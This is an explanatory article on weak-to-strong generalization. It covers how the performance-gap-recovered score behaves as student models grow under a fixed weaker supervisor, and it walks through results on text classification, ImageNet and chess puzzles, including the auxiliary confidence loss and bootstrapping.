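# How weak-to-strong recovery changes as the student model grows and the supervisor stays fixed

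## The experiment and the recovery score

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a large model trained on the answers of a smaller, less accurate model becomes more accurate than the smaller one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI named the effect in December 2023 in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, which describes it on text classification, chess puzzles and a dataset of human preferences. They scored each run by the share of the accuracy gap between the two models that the large model closed. When the small model stayed the same and the large one grew, the change in that share depended on the task.

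A problem in controlling future AI systems motivated the experiment. Developers steer chat assistants largely by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's responses and further training makes highly rated responses more likely. The method depends on raters who can tell good responses from bad ones. Burns and colleagues give the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code, where no rater could reliably judge whether it follows the instructions or is safe to run. Nobody had a system that far beyond its raters, so the team used a small model in place of the human and a large model in place of the more capable system. OpenAI's public announcement of the work, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), presents this setup as an analogy for the future problem. On ordinary tasks the researchers know the correct answers, so they can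 measure how much the poor supervision lowers the large model's performance.

Before the experiment, it was unclear whether the large model would do any better than the small one. It is trained to reproduce the small model's answers, including the mistakes, and if it did this well enough, it would be exactly as accurate as the small model. It might still do better if it could already do most of the task before this training. The labels would then only have to indicate which task to do, and labels with many errors might be enough for that.

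### Three models, one of them fixed

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about language and the world but isn't specialized for any task. Finetuning then continues the training on a much smaller set of examples for one task, each labeled with the desired answer. For their classification tasks, Burns and colleagues replaced the base model's final layer, which scores every possible next token, with a small layer that has two outputs, then finetuned the model.

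The experiment uses pretrained models of two sizes and proceeds in three steps.

1. Finetune the small model on true labels. This is the supervisor. Its predictions on a separate set of examples, which it did not train on, are the weak labels.
2. Finetune the large model on the weak labels. This is the student. It never sees a true label during finetuning.
3. Take a fresh copy of the same large pretrained model and finetune it on true labels. The score it reaches is the ceiling.

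The researchers then test all three models against true labels on a further set of examples. The separate set in step 1 matters because a supervisor's answers on its own training examples would partly repeat the true labels, giving the student better supervision than the researchers intend. When step 2 uses the ordinary training loss with no added method, Burns and colleagues call it naive finetuning, and this method produced the trends discussed here. They describe the ceiling intuitively as everything the strong model knows about the task. In practice, it is the performance the model reaches in one particular finetuning run, so it depends somewhat on the training recipe.

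All the language models were base models from the GPT-4 family, with the same pretraining data and general architecture as GPT-4. The largest took roughly ten million times as much compute to pretrain as the smallest. The series does not include the released models GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so a "GPT-2-level" supervisor means a member of this series with ability comparable to GPT-2's. OpenAI published code for the experiment but not these models, so later tests by other groups rely on open-weight families such as Llama and Qwen. The procedure has changed little, and *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) still sets out the same three steps and score.

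With models of many sizes, a researcher can vary either the supervisor or the student. Enlarging the supervisor changes both the accuracy the student has to beat and the labels it learns from, while enlarging only the student leaves the labels unchanged. The size trend, in this narrow sense, is recovery as a function of student size under one fixed supervisor. It therefore isolates what a larger pretrained model does with identical supervision.

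### What the score measures

Write $W$ for the supervisor's score, $S$ for the student's and $C$ for the ceiling. Burns and colleagues define the performance gap recovered (PGR), or recovery for short, as

$$R = \frac{S - W}{C - W}.$$

If test accuracy is 60% for the supervisor and 70% for the student, and the ceiling is 80%, recovery is 10/20, or 50%. A recovery of 1 (100%) means that the errors in the weak labels did not lower the student's accuracy. At 0, the student is no more accurate than its supervisor. A student that gives the supervisor's answer on every test item always scores 0, because its accuracy is the same. A student can also score 0 by correcting some of the supervisor's errors and making as many new ones. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment on open-weight models, concludes that the method works only as long as the student is not too good at predicting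 the supervisor's labels, which is what it is trained to do.

A negative recovery means that the student did worse than the model that labeled its data. This almost never happened with naive finetuning in OpenAI's experiments, but it has happened elsewhere. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) used AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier trained only on clean photographs, to label photographs from ImageNet-C, a benchmark that covers 19 kinds of image damage, such as blur, noise and frost. Averaged over two versions of the experiment, recovery was below zero for 11 of the 19 kinds. In one version, on images distorted as if seen through rough glass, AlexNet was right 10.7% of the time and the ceiling was 30.9%. Recovery was −9%, so the student scored almost two points below AlexNet.

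Because the formula contains only differences, adding a constant to all three scores does not change recovery. The accuracy available by guessing (50% on a balanced yes-or-no task, far less when a model must name a chess move) therefore has no direct effect. Counting errors instead of correct answers also gives the same value, and *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) writes the score as one reduction in error divided by another. Using a measure that is not a straight-line function of accuracy does change the value. EleutherAI computed recovery from the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so its percentages are not on quite the same scale as OpenAI's.

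The score also doesn't measure absolute performance. A student with 55% accuracy and one with 95% can both have a recovery of 50%.

### When recovery rises and when it falls

Now hold the supervisor fixed and replace the student with a larger one. $W$ does not move. Suppose that the ceiling rises by $\Delta C$ and the student's score changes by $\Delta S$. The new recovery is

$$R' = \frac{(S - W) + \Delta S}{(C - W) + \Delta C}.$$

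Assume that the ceiling was above the supervisor to begin with. Both denominators are then positive, and multiplying out the inequality $R' > R$ leaves $(C - W)\,\Delta S > (S - W)\,\Delta C$. Dividing both sides by $(C - W)\,\Delta C$ gives the condition

$$\frac{\Delta S}{\Delta C} > \frac{S - W}{C - W} = R.$$

Recovery rises only if the student's gain divided by the ceiling's gain, $\Delta S/\Delta C$, is greater than the old recovery. This is because the new recovery is a weighted average of the old recovery and $\Delta S/\Delta C$, with the old gap $C - W$ and the ceiling's gain $\Delta C$ as their respective weights.

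A student can therefore become more accurate with every increase in size while its recovery falls. If its accuracy stays flat, a positive recovery falls as long as the ceiling keeps rising. If the student instead gains a constant fraction of each extra point of ceiling, recovery moves toward that fraction, from above or below, and levels off near it if the ceiling can rise far enough.

The gain a student needs to keep its recovery constant also depends on its starting recovery. At 60% recovery, the student must gain 0.6 points for every point the ceiling rises, while at 10% it needs only 0.1. A recovery curve that stays flat at 10% therefore means that, at each larger size, the student still misses about nine-tenths of the improvement over the supervisor that training on true labels would give.

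Recovery can rise even as the student falls further below its ceiling in absolute terms. The shortfall $C - S$, which is the accuracy lost to bad supervision, equals $(1 - R)(C - W)$, and $C - W$ grows with the ceiling. With a supervisor at 60%, a student that scores 63% under a ceiling of 70% has a recovery of 30% and a shortfall of 7 points. If a larger student scores 75% under a ceiling of 90%, recovery rises to 50% but the shortfall more than doubles to 15 points, so the two measures rank the students differently.

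Burns and colleagues note that on some of their text-classification datasets, larger models do worse even when trained on true labels. If the ceiling falls but stays above the supervisor, recovery can rise even as the student gets worse, provided that the student loses less than $R$ points for each point the ceiling loses.

### The ImageNet example

The cleanest published numbers for trying this out come from a side experiment in image classification. Burns and colleagues used AlexNet as the supervisor on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. The students were two networks pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from images without labels. The team kept these networks frozen and trained only a linear classifier on their internal representations, using 40,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. AlexNet's accuracy was 56.6%. The table below gives the accuracies,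 ceilings and recovery figures that Burns and colleagues report, plus two columns of differences calculated from them.

| Student | Student accuracy (%) | Ceiling (%) | Student minus supervisor | Ceiling minus supervisor | Recovery (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 60.7 | 63.7 | 4.1 | 7.1 | 57.8 |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 64.2 | 74.9 | 7.6 | 18.3 | 41.5 |

The ViT-B/8 student is 3.5 points more accurate than the ResNet-50 student but has a lower recovery score. Its ceiling is 11.2 points higher, so the student gained 31% (3.5/11.2) of the ceiling's gain. Recovery fell because that share is below the 57.8% that ResNet-50 had reached. ViT-B/8 would have needed an accuracy of about 67.2% to keep recovery steady. Someone who needs a classifier and has only AlexNet's labels to train on would still choose ViT-B/8 over ResNet-50.

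The pair is weak evidence about size because it has only two points and the models differ in other ways. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network and ViT-B/8 is a transformer, and the team trained the classifier for 20 passes over the data with ResNet-50 but 5 with ViT-B/8. ViT-B/8 also divides images into small patches, 8 pixels on a side (the "8" in its name). *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021), which introduced DINO, reports that shrinking the patches improves performance more than enlarging the network does. Part of the rise in the ceiling may therefore have little to do with size.

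Later reruns also changed the values considerably. Jeon and colleagues repeated the ResNet-50 case on undamaged ImageNet photographs over five random splits of the data and got a mean recovery of 74.0%, with a standard deviation of 5.7 points. For ViT-B/8, supervised by an AlexNet whose last layer they had retrained, they report accuracies of 54.9% for the supervisor, 66.8% for the student and 74.5% for the ceiling, which gives a recovery of about 61%. The transformer again recovers less, but each student's recovery is 16 to 19 points above its 2023 value, although the ceilings barely changed. The 2023 difference between the two students was only 16 points. In *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025), another rerun with ViT-B/8 also produced a more accurate student than OpenAI's, and the only stated difference in set-up was how the linear classifier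 was trained on the weak labels. Given these numbers, I would not put much weight on the drop from 57.8% to 41.5% as evidence about large students.

Given these numbers, the drop from 57.8% to 41.5% is weak evidence about large students, but it still illustrates the arithmetic well.

### Small gaps make the score unstable

Small changes in student accuracy can move recovery a lot. In the ResNet-50 rerun, recovery rose by 16 points to 74.0%, which implies a student accuracy of about 62.0%, only 1.3 points above OpenAI's 60.7%. Recovery is so sensitive because it is divided by $C - W$, the gap between the ceiling and the supervisor, so each extra point of student accuracy adds $1/(C - W)$. That is about 14 percentage points when the gap is 7.1 points, between 5 and 6 when it is 18.3, and 100 when it is 1. Errors in measuring $W$ and $C$ are also divided by this gap.

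The test set is a sample, so each measured accuracy has some sampling error. With 10,000 test images and an accuracy near 60%, the standard error is about half a percentage point. Dividing that by each student's gap gives an error of roughly 7 points of recovery for ResNet-50 and under 3 for ViT-B/8. The actual errors are probably somewhat smaller, because all the models are tested on the same images and some of the sampling error cancels out.

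Jeon and colleagues' text experiments include a more extreme case. On a set of Amazon reviews, the supervisor scored 69.74% and the ceiling was 71.33%, a gap of 1.59 points. Naive finetuning brought the student to 70.23%. That half-point gain over the supervisor is a recovery of 31%, but it would be less than 3% on their ImageNet task. A different training method, which combines several supervisors, left the student at 66.29%, about 3.5 points below the supervisor, for a reported recovery of −218%. On ImageNet, the same method left the student 4.9 points below the supervisor, but the recovery was −24%.

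The score becomes meaningless when the supervisor and the ceiling perform almost equally well. EleutherAI left four of its datasets out of its later comparisons because supervisor, student and ceiling all scored above 0.999 out of 1, which left almost nothing to recover. If the supervisor beats the ceiling, the denominator is negative, so a student worse than both gets a positive score. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats recovery as invalid in such cases and leaves the table cells blank. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) uses plain test accuracy for its main comparisons, on the ground that differences in recovery between supervisors were not informative.

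When the supervisor is fixed, the smallest students are barely larger than it, and their ceilings are usually the closest to the supervisor's accuracy. The left end of a recovery curve is therefore its least reliable part, and a slope that depends on the first point or two may be noise. To guard against this, readers can check the accuracy curves for student and ceiling alongside the recovery curve.

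Burns and colleagues plotted both for their language models, holding each supervisor fixed while the student grew. Recovery rose with student size on text classification and fell on chess puzzles. It stayed low, usually near 10%, at every student size on reward modeling, where the model predicts which of two chatbot responses a person preferred.

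## Text classification: recovery rises with student size

The text-classification result summarizes 22 public datasets. Five contain questions about a passage or a conversation (BoolQ, CosmosQA, DREAM, MultiRC and QuAIL), and seven test science knowledge or common sense (HellaSwag, MCTACO, OpenBookQA, PIQA, QuaRTz, SciQ and Social IQa). Four concern the meaning or grammar of sentences (ANLI, CoLA, PAWS and WiC), and two involve judging whether a text is positive or negative (SST-2 and Twitter Sentiment). The last four come from ETHICS, a collection of moral judgments, and cover justice, deontology, virtue and utilitarianism.

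### Turning the datasets into yes-or-no items

Burns and colleagues converted every dataset to binary classification. For multiple-choice questions, they paired the question with each possible answer and labeled the pair 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong. They then kept equal numbers of correct and wrong answers for each question.

An invented question in the style of SciQ could be "Which gas do plants take in during photosynthesis?", with the options carbon dioxide, oxygen, helium and nitrogen. Pairing the question with each option gives four items, one correct and three wrong. Balancing keeps two of them, the question with "carbon dioxide" (label 1) and the question with one wrong answer, for example "helium" (label 0). The model sees one proposed answer at a time, so it can't compare the options. Random guessing would be right half the time, instead of a quarter of the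 time on the original question.

In ANLI, which has no multiple-choice questions, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The team merged the last two answers into one, leaving two labels. If one label still made up more than 55% of a dataset, they dropped items at random until the two labels were equally common. The test sets are also balanced.

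To produce the weak labels, the team split each dataset in half, trained the supervisor on the first half and had it label the second. Items that shared a question or a premise always went into the same half. Otherwise the supervisor could have trained on an item giving "carbon dioxide" as the right answer and then labeled the "helium" item for the same question. The labels were soft, meaning the student received the supervisor's probability for each answer rather than only its choice.

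### Recovery under naive finetuning

Burns and colleagues computed the median recovery across datasets for each supervisor-student pair. With the supervisor fixed, median recovery rose as the student grew. It also rose with the size of the supervisor. Recovery was above 20% even when very weak supervisors were paired with students that had used many orders of magnitude more compute, and it was often above 50% for the largest students. Results were qualitatively similar on a subset of the datasets when the team froze the models and trained only a linear classifier on top.

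Two of the published figures for large gaps seem to conflict. In their introduction, Burns and colleagues write that GPT-4 typically recovers about half of the gap when a GPT-2-level model supervises it. Later they give a median of about 25% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student, also GPT-4. The most likely explanation is that the smallest supervisor is weaker than the GPT-2-level one. Since recovery rises with supervisor size, GPT-4 would then recover less under it.

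This is an inference, and one detail fits it less well. With the added loss term described below, the same two passages give a recovery of nearly 80%, one for a GPT-2-level supervisor and the other for the smallest supervisor. Either the added term makes the supervisor's size matter much less, or "GPT-2-level" loosely describes the smallest supervisors. For the size trend at the widest gap, 25% is the safer number because it refers to a specific pair of models and statistic.

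That number also limits the naive trend. Recovery was almost never negative, so under the smallest supervisor it can't have risen by much more than 25 percentage points across the whole range of students. Later in the paper, Burns and colleagues describe recovery on text classification and reward modeling together as increasing or roughly constant as the gap between supervisor and student grows. Recovery does rise in their text classification data, but under the weakest supervisor it remains far below full recovery even at the end of the trend.

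### How much the datasets differ

Median recovery can rise while recovery falls sharply on some datasets. Suppose there are only three datasets, and a small student recovers 10%, 30% and 50% on them, while a larger student recovers 45%, 40% and 5%. The median rises from 30% to 40%, even though recovery on the third dataset falls by 45 percentage points and the mean stays at 30%. With 22 datasets, recovery can fall on more of them without lowering the median. Readers also can't calculate the median recovery from the median accuracies, because the dataset with the median recovery may not be the one with the median accuracy.

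Burns and colleagues published a separate accuracy plot for each dataset, but for confidentiality they replaced the dataset names with numbers in shuffled order. Readers can compare the curves but can't tell which one belongs to BoolQ or SciQ. The plots therefore don't show whether the rise comes mainly from one kind of task, such as reading comprehension or moral judgment, though task type would be an obvious place to look for the cause.

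The accompanying text does establish that the datasets behave differently. Some show inverse scaling, the fall in accuracy under true labels mentioned earlier, which can raise the median recovery by lowering the ceiling, even if the student doesn't improve. For example, if the supervisor scores 60%, the student 65% and the ceiling is 80%, recovery is 25%. If a larger student scores 64% and its ceiling is 70%, recovery is 40%.

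Later tests on open-weight models do name their datasets, but some of these are nearly useless for measuring recovery. EleutherAI set aside four, OpenBookQA and three of the ETHICS datasets, because every model scored almost perfectly on them. Such high scores on OpenBookQA's science questions are surprising for a supervisor with half a billion parameters. One possible cause is a pattern in the converted items that reveals the answer.

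HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short description, has the opposite problem. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) dropped it because both the small and the large models often scored below 60%, where guessing gives 50%. With scores that low, the gap between supervisor and ceiling can be too small for a stable recovery figure. Taking the median over many datasets gives some protection, since one extreme value moves it very little.

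### The auxiliary confidence loss

Naive finetuning rewards the student for matching the supervisor even when the supervisor is wrong. Burns and colleagues tried to reduce this effect by adding an auxiliary confidence loss, a second term in the training loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own current answer.

Let $f(x)$ be the probability of "yes" that the student gives for item $x$, and $f_w(x)$ the probability in the weak label. Cross-entropy, written CE, is the ordinary classification loss, which is smallest when the student's probability equals the target. The new loss is

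$$L_{\text{conf}} = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f_t(x)\big).$$

The term $\hat f_t(x)$ is a hard version of the student's own answer: 1 if $f(x)$ is above a threshold $t$, and 0 otherwise. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much this answer counts relative to the weak label. Because cross-entropy is linear in its target, the two terms combine into one:

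$$L_{\text{conf}} = \text{CE}\big(f(x),\; (1-\alpha)\,f_w(x) + \alpha\,\hat f_t(x)\big).$$

So the method amounts to ordinary training on altered labels. For each batch of 32 items, it works as follows.

1. The student computes its probability of "yes" for every item in the batch.
2. The algorithm sets $t$ so that exactly half of these probabilities lie above it.
3. It replaces each probability above $t$ with 1 and each of the others with 0.
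4. It averages these hard answers with the weak labels, using weights $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$.
5. The student trains on the averages as if they were the labels.

The moving threshold keeps the student from reinforcing a tendency to answer "yes" to everything. It also relies on outside information, that half of the correct answers are "yes", which is true here only because Burns and colleagues balanced the data. For unbalanced data, they suggest estimating the proportion from the supervisor's predictions. Balancing the answers this way made little difference for most pairs of models and most datasets, but it helped significantly in a few cases. They consider it practical only for tasks with a small number of possible answers.

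The weight $\alpha$ rises linearly from 0 over the first 20% of training, stopping at 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for all others. The table shows the resulting target, calculated from the formula, for an item on which the student currently favors "yes", so that $\hat f_t(x) = 1$.

| Supervisor's probability of "yes" | Target, naive finetuning | Target, $\alpha = 0.5$ | Target, $\alpha = 0.75$ |
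|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.950 | 0.975 |
| 0.30 | 0.300 | 0.650 | 0.825 |
| 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.525 | 0.763 |

In the second row, the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3. Naive finetuning would train the student toward that value, and so toward answering "no". With $\alpha = 0.5$, the target stays above one half, so a student that starts at 0.8 would move lower but still answer "yes". With $\alpha = 0.75$, its probability would rise slightly.

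In general, once $\alpha$ exceeds 0.5, the target for an item stays on the side of the student's hard answer, however strongly the supervisor disagrees. The student's answer may still change, because training on other items updates the same model. But the weak labels have the most influence early in training, while $\alpha$ is small. With a final weight of 0.75, $\alpha$ passes 0.5 after about 13% of training.

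Reinforcing the student's answers helps only if they are more accurate than the supervisor's. When the two disagree on a yes-or-no item, exactly one is right, so a student that is more accurate overall must be right in more than half of these disagreements. Siding with it then removes more errors than it adds. A large pretrained model is more likely to have become more accurate than its supervisor by the time the weight is substantial, so the method should help large students most.

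Burns and colleagues found that the confidence loss did slightly worse than naive finetuning for the smaller students, but raised median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80% for the largest student under the smallest supervisor. On many datasets the student came close to its ceiling even under the smallest supervisors. On some others the method helped little or did harm, for instance where the student was not much larger than the supervisor or where accuracy fell with size even under true labels.

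The confidence loss makes the size trend steeper because it lowers recovery a little for the smallest students and raises it a lot for the largest. However, the largest students also train with a higher $\alpha$, so the steeper trend combines the effects of size and $\alpha$. Training all sizes with the same $\alpha$ would separate the two. Later work mostly uses a single value. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* describes the method with a fixed weight that is usually 0.5, and EleutherAI also used 0.5.

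Burns and colleagues adjusted the method's settings using only smaller models and 8 of the 22 datasets, holding out GPT-4 and the other 14 datasets, so there is less reason to worry that the 80% comes from tuning the method on the cases where it did best. However, they say that they compared students against true labels many times while developing their methods, which a developer without true labels could not do.

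Several related methods worked less well. Training only on the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the supervisor was most confident helped when the weak labels were very poor, around 60% accurate, but stopped helping at around 70% to 80%. Penalizing student probabilities near one half, without turning the student's answers into hard labels, looked promising for linear classifiers trained on frozen models, but generally did worse than the confidence loss in full finetuning. It also gave negative results on strongly unbalanced data.

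### Tests on open-weight models

EleutherAI repeated the text-classification experiment with Qwen1.5-0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B, which has 16 times as many parameters, as the student. The group used the same 22 datasets, counted SciQ twice (with and without its supporting passages), and added two more, for 25 in all. It removed four with near-perfect scores, and recovery was positive on all 21 that remained. Its default training included the confidence loss, so this is not strictly a result about naive finetuning. The group also used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only a small set of weights added to each model, whereas Burns and colleagues updated the full models.

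EleutherAI compared the confidence loss with ordinary cross-entropy on 21 datasets, and the confidence loss gave better results on 16 of them. The difference was not significant at the usual 0.05 level in either of two one-sided tests. A paired t-test, which tests whether the average difference is above zero, gave p = 0.135. A Wilcoxon test, which uses the ranks of the differences and so depends less on extreme values, gave p = 0.079.

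If each method were equally likely to win on each dataset, 16 or more wins out of 21 would happen only about 1.3% of the time. Tests that account for the size of the differences give weaker evidence, which suggests that some of the five losses were large compared with the typical win. The win count also somewhat overstates the evidence because the two versions of SciQ are not independent.

EleutherAI had reason to expect a small effect. To place its two models on OpenAI's curves, the group assumed that GPT-4 has about 2 trillion parameters and that training compute grows with the square of the parameter count. By that estimate, Llama 3 8B used about 256 times as much compute as the supervisor, while OpenAI's largest and smallest models differ by a factor of about ten million. In the matching part of OpenAI's plot, the confidence loss and naive finetuning give similar results. The weak result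 is therefore compatible with a method that helps only at larger sizes, but it doesn't confirm that.

The group's other attempts to improve on ordinary weak-to-strong training also failed to produce consistent gains. In one, which ran for two rounds, the trained student relabeled its training data and a fresh copy of the model learned from the new labels. In another, the student trained only on examples it was unsure about. EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training may already bring out nearly everything the larger model knows about these tasks, and adds that its negative results may not carry over to larger models. The first suggestion seems too strong where students still fall short of their ceilings, because that gap is evidence that the model knows more than the training brought out.

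Testing whether recovery changes with student size requires at least two students under the same supervisor, so a single pair of models cannot show a trend. EleutherAI's experiment supports the claim that students of this size recover part of the gap on many text datasets, but it does not show whether a 70-billion-parameter student would recover more.

Goel and colleagues used a closer design. They trained three students on the labels of each of four supervisors, which had between 1 and 3 billion parameters, on 15 of the original 22 datasets, for 180 runs. The students were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, so the largest had only about 1.3 times as many parameters as the smallest. Each student also came from a different family, so any difference between them could reflect their pretraining data as easily as their size. All the students trained with the confidence loss, so the runs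 do not measure the trend under naive finetuning either.

Goel and colleagues also use a different score. They report how much a student improves over its own starting accuracy, which they measure after training a new yes-or-no classifier on it. Averaged over all runs, the students started at 75.1%. The supervisors scored 4.1 points above that, the students trained on weak labels 7.4 points above it, and the students trained on true labels 11.2 points above it. Recovery from these averages is 3.3/7.1, or about 46%. This is broadly in line with the 2023 results, but it is a ratio of averages over every pair and dataset, not a median for one supervisor.

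Goel and colleagues also excluded some weaker supervisors, which matters if their results are read as a test of wide gaps. They removed SmolLM 1.7B, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B after some students trained on these models' labels ended up less accurate than they had started. (The paper's table of models still lists Llama-3.2-1B among the supervisors kept, so the exact lower end of the range is unclear.) Recovery can be positive even when a student loses accuracy. If a supervisor scores 60% and training on its labels takes a student from 75% down to 70%, recovery is positive because the student is still ten points better than the supervisor. A rising recovery curve could therefore, in principle, include many students that the weak labels made less accurate.

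In these runs, students gained more on datasets where their errors overlapped less with the supervisor's. The overlap depended mostly on the dataset and varied little between pairs of models, which is unsurprising given how close the students were in size.

A proper test could use the Qwen2.5 family. A 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor could label data for students of 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, which would vary student size by a factor of 48 within one family. Goel and colleagues already used Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters in a separate part of their paper, on language models that grade other models' answers.

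*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) varies the student's size under the same smaller teachers, but it studies distillation during pretraining, in which a model learns from another's predictions while it is still learning to predict text. Both models train on 50 billion tokens, so only their size differs. Smaller teachers still improved larger students' accuracy on downstream tasks and their prediction of unfamiliar kinds of text. On text like the training data, they helped less, particularly when the student was large, and every smaller teacher made the student with 8 billion parameters worse. These results are changes in performance, not recovery scores, so they don't contradict the 2023 trend on text classification. They do show that the direction of the effect can depend on the measure, even with the same teachers and students.

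## Chess puzzles: recovery falls with student size

In the chess experiment, by contrast, recovery falls as the student grows. Each item is a puzzle from Lichess, a chess website, with a position from a game and the best sequence of moves from there. Burns and colleagues ask only for the first move, which the model has to produce itself instead of judging whether a proposed answer is correct. The models again come from the GPT-4 series, and the students learn from a smaller model's answers.

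### From a list of moves to the best move

The model's input is the list of all moves in the game so far, in standard chess notation, and it continues the text with the next move. In one of the two puzzles that Burns and colleagues print, the list ends with White's 22nd move, which puts a rook on c1. The correct continuation is Qxc1+, in which Black's queen captures that rook and gives check. White's bishop can take the queen, but this opens the e-file (the column of squares marked e), and Black's rook moves down it to e1 and gives checkmate. To answer correctly, a model has to infer the position of every piece from the two players' 43 moves and then find a queen sacrifice.

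Lichess treats each attempt as a game between a person and the puzzle, and rates both on the Elo scale, where a higher number means a stronger player or a harder puzzle. The queen sacrifice is one of the easier puzzles, with a rating of 695. The other printed puzzle, rated 2253, starts after 41 moves by each side, and its answer is a queen move that captures nothing.

An answer counts only if it exactly matches the listed move, so a sensible second-best move scores the same as an illegal one, and guessing adds almost nothing to accuracy. The supervisor trains on 50,000 puzzles with true labels, then labels another 50,000 for the student, giving only its most probable move for each. The test set has another 5,000 puzzles, so the standard error of each accuracy is at most about 0.7 percentage points.

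The pretraining data for these models included chess games in the same notation, all between players rated 1800 or higher. The moves in those games are often not the best ones, but a base model that predicts the next move of a fairly strong player will still solve some puzzles without finetuning.

### Recovery and accuracy in the 2023 experiment

For a given supervisor, recovery fell as the student grew. Recovery rose substantially with supervisor size and could exceed 40% when the student was only slightly larger than its supervisor. With the smallest supervisors, recovery was close to zero and the accuracy curves looked flat, so students of every size did barely better than their supervisor.

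In chess, recovery fell as the student grew and rose as the supervisor grew, so it seems to depend mainly on the size gap between the two models. On text classification, by contrast, median recovery rose when either model was larger.

Recovery would fall even if the students' accuracy stayed flat, because the ceiling rises with size. The decline alone therefore doesn't show that larger students are less accurate. Burns and colleagues describe the chess accuracy curves as concave and "potentially exhibiting inverse scaling", so at least some of them may bend downward. Elsewhere they say the curves flatten as the gap between supervisor and student grows. Flattening is the safer description, and it is still striking because the larger models do much better when trained on true labels.

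The decline must come mostly from mid-sized supervisors. Recovery under the smallest supervisors is near zero throughout, so it has little room to fall, and the largest supervisors have few larger students to teach. Burns and colleagues plot the results as curves and state only the few values given above, so the exact size of the drop is hard to state. The drop is unlikely to be just an effect of small denominators at the left end of the curves, because the students' accuracy itself stops rising.

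### Students that play worse than before finetuning

Burns and colleagues also tested each base model on the puzzles zero-shot, without any finetuning, and larger models were more accurate. In some cases, a student finetuned on a much weaker supervisor's labels solved fewer puzzles than the same model had solved before finetuning.

The recovery score cannot show this loss because it does not include the student's starting performance. Goel and colleagues later dropped three supervisors from their text experiments because of the same kind of loss.

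The loss may also explain why larger students gain so little. Larger students start finetuning with more chess ability, but the labels are no better. A weak supervisor's labels might still improve a small model that solves few puzzles, but a large model that already finds better moves than the labels contain is trained to give up some of them. The zero-shot comparison shows that weak labels can make a student worse, though Burns and colleagues say this happens only "in some cases". It doesn't prove that this causes the flat curves.

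### Bootstrapping through intermediate sizes

If recovery is high across small gaps and low across large ones, several small steps might work better than one large step. Burns and colleagues tested this with a method they call bootstrapping. The smallest model labels puzzles for a somewhat larger model, which then labels puzzles for an even larger one. Each chain had three rounds of training, two for intermediate models and one for the final student, and each round used 50,000 new puzzles.

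Bootstrapping increased recovery on chess, especially for the larger students, and accuracy kept rising with student size instead of flattening. Large models can therefore benefit from supervision that begins with the same small model. This does not strictly reverse the size trend, because the final student learns from different labels than the original supervisor would have given it.

In an invented example of this gain, the supervisor's accuracy is 20% and the ceilings at three larger sizes are 30%, 45% and 60%. If each step recovers 40% of the gap between the model giving the labels and the next ceiling, accuracy rises from 20% to 24%, then 32.4%, then 43.4%. The last student has then recovered 59% of the gap between the original supervisor and its own ceiling. Training it directly on the original supervisor's labels, at 10% recovery, would give only 24%.

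More generally, let $A$ be the accuracy of the last intermediate model and $r$ the share of the gap between $A$ and the final ceiling $C$ that the final student recovers. If direct training from a supervisor with accuracy $W$ has recovery $R$, the chain ends with the better student when

$$(1-r)(C-A) < (1-R)(C-W).$$

Each side is the accuracy still missing at the end. In chess, both factors on the left are smaller, because $r$ is for a small step and $A$ is higher than $W$.

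In preliminary experiments, bootstrapping brought only small improvements on text and none on reward modeling. Burns and colleagues find this unsurprising, since recovery in those two settings rose or stayed roughly constant as the gap widened, which gave small steps no advantage. This explanation is incomplete, because by the inequality above, the chain still does better when $r$ equals $R$, as long as the intermediate model is better than the original supervisor. With the invented ceilings and a constant 10% recovery per step, the final student reaches 27.1%, a recovery of 18% instead of 10%.

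There should have been some gain unless the later steps recovered less than the direct experiments predict. One plausible reason is that the intermediate models learned from weak labels and may carry forward the first supervisor's mistakes. That would make them worse supervisors than equally accurate models trained on true labels. In chess, the advantage of a small step could be large enough to outweigh this. For reward modeling, the expected gain may also have been too small to detect in a preliminary experiment.

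The chess comparison between chained and direct training is also slightly uneven, because a chain of three rounds uses 150,000 weakly labeled puzzles in total and direct training uses 50,000. The final student is trained on 50,000 puzzles in both cases, but a fairer test would add a student trained directly on 150,000 puzzles labeled by the first supervisor.

### A later test with Qwen and OLMo models

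*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) provides the closest later test of the chess trend. It also uses Lichess puzzles, and it varies the student within each of two open-weight model families while keeping that family's supervisor fixed. The Qwen3 supervisor has 0.6 billion parameters and its students have up to 14 billion, while the OLMo 2 supervisor has 1 billion and its students have up to 13 billion.

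Uzunoğlu and colleagues use a prompt that lists the square of every piece, whose turn it is and details such as castling rights, so the model doesn't have to reconstruct the board from a list of moves. The base models scored 0% on this task and often failed to write a valid move. The researchers therefore trained each supervisor briefly on 10,000 puzzles with true labels. The Qwen supervisor then solved 6.9% of the test puzzles, and the OLMo supervisor solved 28.5%. In the naive condition, students trained on the supervisor's moves for 50,000 randomly chosen puzzles. The ceiling models trained on 50,000 puzzles with true labels.

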